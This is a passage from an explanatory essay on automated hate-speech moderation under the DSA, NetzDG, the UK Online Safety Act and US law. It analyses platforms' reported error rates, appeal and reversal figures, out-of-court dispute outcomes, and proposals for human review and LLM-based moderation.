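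In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked whether a person has made the kind of choice that the First Amendment protects if a company tells an AI model to remove whatever is "hateful" and the model determines what that means. The court did not decide this. A detailed written policy, with people handling the uncertain cases, would make it easier to argue that the choice was the company's own.

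The laws put pressure on companies in different directions:

| Law | Pressure to remove | Protection against wrongful removal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, NetzDG | Fines of up to 50 million euros | Weak at first; a right to request review from 2021 |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue | Complaints procedures and a duty to consider free expression |
| EU, DSA | Duty to act on reports of illegal content; fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Reasons, complaints and outside review, backed by the same fines |
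| US, *Moody* | None from this ruling | None from this ruling |

The DSA is more balanced than NetzDG because a company can be fined for denying users a proper explanation or appeal. But neither the EU nor the UK fines a company for each permitted post it removes. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. Most removals therefore depend on rules that companies write, even where the law defines illegal hate speech.

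### Error rates under the DSA

The DSA requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. A common template now makes these reports easier to compare, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to use the template, which cover the second half of 2025. The table gives some of the platforms' self-reported figures, for all types of violation together.

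| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

High accuracy can hide poor recall, as in the first example of a million posts. Facebook reported 100% accuracy while missing nearly half of all violations, and YouTube reported almost 99% while its software found hardly any violations.

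The figures also seem to describe very different samples. If a platform calculated all three from one set of posts, the share of that set that broke the rules, v, follows from

1 − accuracy = v × (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

For TikTok, v is about 96%, and for X about 75%. The share of ordinary posts that break the rules is far smaller, so both companies probably tested their software on posts that it or users had already flagged. Recall on such a sample is a poor guide to how much hate speech goes unnoticed. Snapchat's figures can't all come from the same set of posts, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least about 90%, and Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged results from different countries.

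Changes in method can look like changes in performance. TikTok (2025) reported accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025 and 91.8% for the second half, when it used the new template. A decline in its software probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

The law also requires a breakdown by official EU language, which could reveal whether speakers of some languages lose more permitted posts. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Figures for hate speech alone in each language would be more useful than an average over spam, nudity and everything else.

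None of these requirements covers confidence scores. The template requires overall error rates, but platforms don't have to disclose their thresholds, their calibration or the score of a particular post. A regulator could therefore learn, for example, that 4% of a platform's automated removals were wrong, but not whether those posts had scores of 0.6 or 0.99. Sending such posts to reviewers would help if the scores were near 0.6, but if they were near 0.99, the platform would need a better classifier.

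### Reasons and complaints

When a platform removes or demotes a post, the DSA requires it to give the author a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the rule and facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automation and explain how to challenge the decision. Platforms also send a version without personal data to a public database, which received 630 million statements from eight social networks in the second half of 2025.

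Some of these statements are doubtful. X marked almost all of its decisions as not automated, although it made them nearly instantly. Trujillo and colleagues point out that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked no statements as fully automated. Users who receive such a statement may wrongly believe that a person has already considered their post.

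Turner (2026) says in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta now tells nearly all affected users when it restricts content because a government reported it as illegal. This matters for free expression because users may want to challenge the government as well as the platform.

An author who disagrees with a platform's decision can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months, as can someone whose report of hate speech it rejected. The final decision on the complaint can't be solely automated. In January 2026, members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission how it enforces this rule. The rule would forbid what happened in 2023 to a user who had posted a video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. According to the Oversight Board, software removed the video because of a classifier score, then rejected the appeal on the same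 basis without anyone looking at the video. An appeal adds very little when it relies on the same score as the original decision.

The Commission counted 165 million appealed decisions in two years and found that platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates that platforms reversed 39% in the second half of 2025 (17.7 million of 45.3 million decided complaints). The rate was 46% for TikTok but under 10% for YouTube. These figures cover every kind of violation and include online shops, so they are not reversal rates for hate speech.

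Precision doesn't depend on who complains, so it is closer to "a self-graded error rate" than the reversal rate, which Maynard calls the closest thing to one that the DSA provides. But complaints can help to check the precision figure. TikTok reported about 259 million actions on its own initiative, and at a precision of 97.6%, roughly 6.2 million of those would be wrong. It reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because some complaints may concern posts that TikTok left up and the precision figure covers only automated decisions. Still, many people never complain, so a regulator should ask TikTok why reversals exceed the estimated errors.

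YouTube's low rate may mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is more reluctant to admit them. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that large platforms issued for clearly unfounded complaints. Such suspensions can stop abuse of the system, but a user who has lost several appeals over a misunderstood dialect could lose the right to have the next one considered.

The largest companies can afford to review complaints properly. TikTok's 15.4 million complaints come to about 84,000 a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 350 eight-hour shifts a day. Drecksler (2026) reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, even after a 41% cut since October 2024.

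### Disputes outside the platform

If the complaint fails, a user in the EU can take the dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. In hate speech cases where it could see the content, the centre disagreed with 35 of 77 removals (45%) and with 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave content up (70%), according to its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026.

Both figures show that platforms often misapply their own hate speech rules in disputed cases, both by removing content they should allow and by leaving up content they should remove. The large number of disputes about content left up doesn't prove that under-detection is the bigger problem, because organisations that monitor hate speech can submit many cases, while someone who has had one joke removed may never have heard of the service.

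In 72% of its decisions, the Appeals Centre never received the content and ruled for the user by default. Platforms lost 88% of all cases if those defaults are counted as losses, and 59% of the cases that were reviewed. Differences in how defaults are counted probably explain much of the gap between the 85.5% loss rate that Maynard found for all such bodies in late 2025 and the 52% that the Commission gave for the first half of that year.

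Platforms don't have to follow the rulings, and the Appeals Centre often can't find out whether they did. YouTube at first sent it no content, and a spokesperson told Courthouse News that the Appeals Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. YouTube has since sent some content. Few users take their disputes outside the platform. There was about one outside dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided.

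### One joke, from removal to restoration

Suppose the bride's brother posts the earlier joke about Poles under the wedding photos. The joke breaks no rule, but the classifier gives it a 0.93 probability of being hateful, which is above the 0.9 threshold for automatic removal.

1. The software removes the post on Saturday evening. It should record the score, the threshold and the version of the classifier, so that a reviewer or regulator can later reconstruct the decision.
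2. The brother receives a statement of reasons. It should say that software made the decision, that nobody read the post, and that the rule concerns ethnic insults. The score itself would be little use to him. "93% hateful" could sound like a finding about his character, and people trying to evade the filter could use exact scores to test new wordings.
3. He complains and explains that he is the bride's brother. The platform can now run the classifier again with his explanation and the thread. If the score falls to 0.3, his complaint should move up the queue. If it stays at 0.93, a person still has to consider it.
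4. A reviewer opens the thread without seeing either score, restores the post and cancels any penalty on the account.
5. The platform adds the case to its record of confident mistakes. If random audits find many more like it, the platform needs to correct the scores or send such jokes to people before removal.

If the reviewer rejects the complaint, the brother can go to an outside body. The recorded score would help that body determine whether software had made the decision and whether the platform had lowered its threshold that week, but not whether the joke was hateful.

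The third step depends on users being able to explain themselves, which Meta introduced an option for on the Board's recommendation. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals, and eight in ten users who appealed chose to give context. Of those, one in three said the post was a joke, and one in five said it was meant to raise awareness. Some were surely making excuses, but a reviewer can check the claim against the thread.

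The Commission has nonetheless preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree or provide evidence, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Meta denies breaking the law. Both accounts could be right, since an appeals form can make it easy to tick a box marked "joke" but harder to show why the joke was harmless.

### When the appeal comes too late

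The brother may get his joke back on Monday, after most of the guests have stopped looking at the photos. A delay can defeat the purpose of a post about a demonstration or an election. McSherry (2026), in *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, accepts that perfect moderation with swift appeals is impossible at this scale, but argues that powerful platforms must still come reasonably close, especially when speech affects political participation.

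Suppose a post loses half of its remaining audience every 12 hours. If the platform restores it after 24 hours, a quarter of the audience is left. After 48 hours, about 6% is left. The Appeals Centre took an average of 65 days to decide a case, by which time an election post would have almost no audience. A platform therefore can't rely on appeals to keep the harm from a wrongful removal small.

A late appeal can still remove a penalty from an account, correct a bank of forbidden images or reveal a fault that affects other posts. To preserve a post's original audience, though, the platform has to avoid the mistake or find it within hours. Before an election, it could treat wrongful removals of political posts as more serious errors, so that software removes fewer of these posts without review. It could also move complaints about current events to the front of the queue.

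An alert before publication avoids the wait. Meta introduced one after the Board criticised the removal of a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot". The alert let users edit a post before software removed it, and it appeared for more than 100 million pieces of content over 12 weeks in 2023. But people may soften lawful political speech because a classifier misread it.

Delay also harms people who report hate speech. If a threat stays up for two months before an outside body finds that it broke the rules, nearly everyone who would see it already has. Faster appeals would reduce the harm both from wrongly removing posts and from wrongly leaving them up.

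### Proposals for human control

In July 2026, EFF recommended that automation help human moderators rather than replace them, and that people decide appeals promptly after hearing the user's explanation. It said companies should disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias, check their contractors and publish assessments of its effect on human rights. It also said lawmakers should not require automated moderation or dictate technical choices that favour or disfavour particular expression.

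The demand for human moderators conflicts most with current practice. TikTok's automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. Spending one minute on each of its 259 million actions in the EU would have required roughly 4,100 people working five days a week. That is only slightly more than the number of EU moderators TikTok has now, though they already have other work, and careful decisions about doubtful posts take longer than a minute. Checking every hate speech removal would take far fewer people, so Dietrich's objection that human review can't cope with the scale is weaker for a rich company reviewing removals under a single policy, though it remains strong for small platforms.

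Law professors Evelyn Aswad and Paolo Carozza reviewed more than five years of the Oversight Board's work and concluded that global human rights standards provide a helpful framework for moderation decisions, although applying them to companies needs more work (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Aswad & Carozza on Global Free Expression Standards for Content Moderation*, 2026). They see these standards as a response to *Moody*, which protects companies' expression and leaves users with little protection.

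Both co-chair the Board whose work they assess, so their favourable conclusion needs support from others. Dvoskin (2022), in *What the United Nations Guiding Principles for Business and Human Rights*, is much more critical and argues that the Board uses international law in an "imaginative and incoherent fashion". If so, a company could describe almost any rule as compatible with human rights.

The standards are more useful for judging a platform's reasons for relying on classifier confidence than for choosing a threshold. The proportionality test can't determine whether the threshold should be 0.90 or 0.93, but it gives users and regulators grounds to ask what harm an automatic removal prevents, how many innocent posts it affects, and why a person could not check them first. A platform could not answer these questions well if it had never measured its wrongful removals.

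The Board now has to apply such principles to language models. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues responded to Meta's March 2026 plans in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages, but also called for independent oversight, published test results and regular audits of how the models perform in practice.

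In October the Oversight Board opened a consultation to inform guidance for the whole industry. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks how systems should route content and escalate it to people, how users should be able to appeal, and how companies should test the models. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system. That should make its advice better informed, but outsiders will need published error rates to check it.

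Routing can't depend on confidence alone, because a model that hasn't learned a coded term may be wrong with high confidence. In its reply, CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes a video celebrating the Holocaust in which a juice box emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model could misread this video as it could the "umbrellas" post. The Board could ask companies to have people check some high-confidence decisions and any post that several experts have reported.
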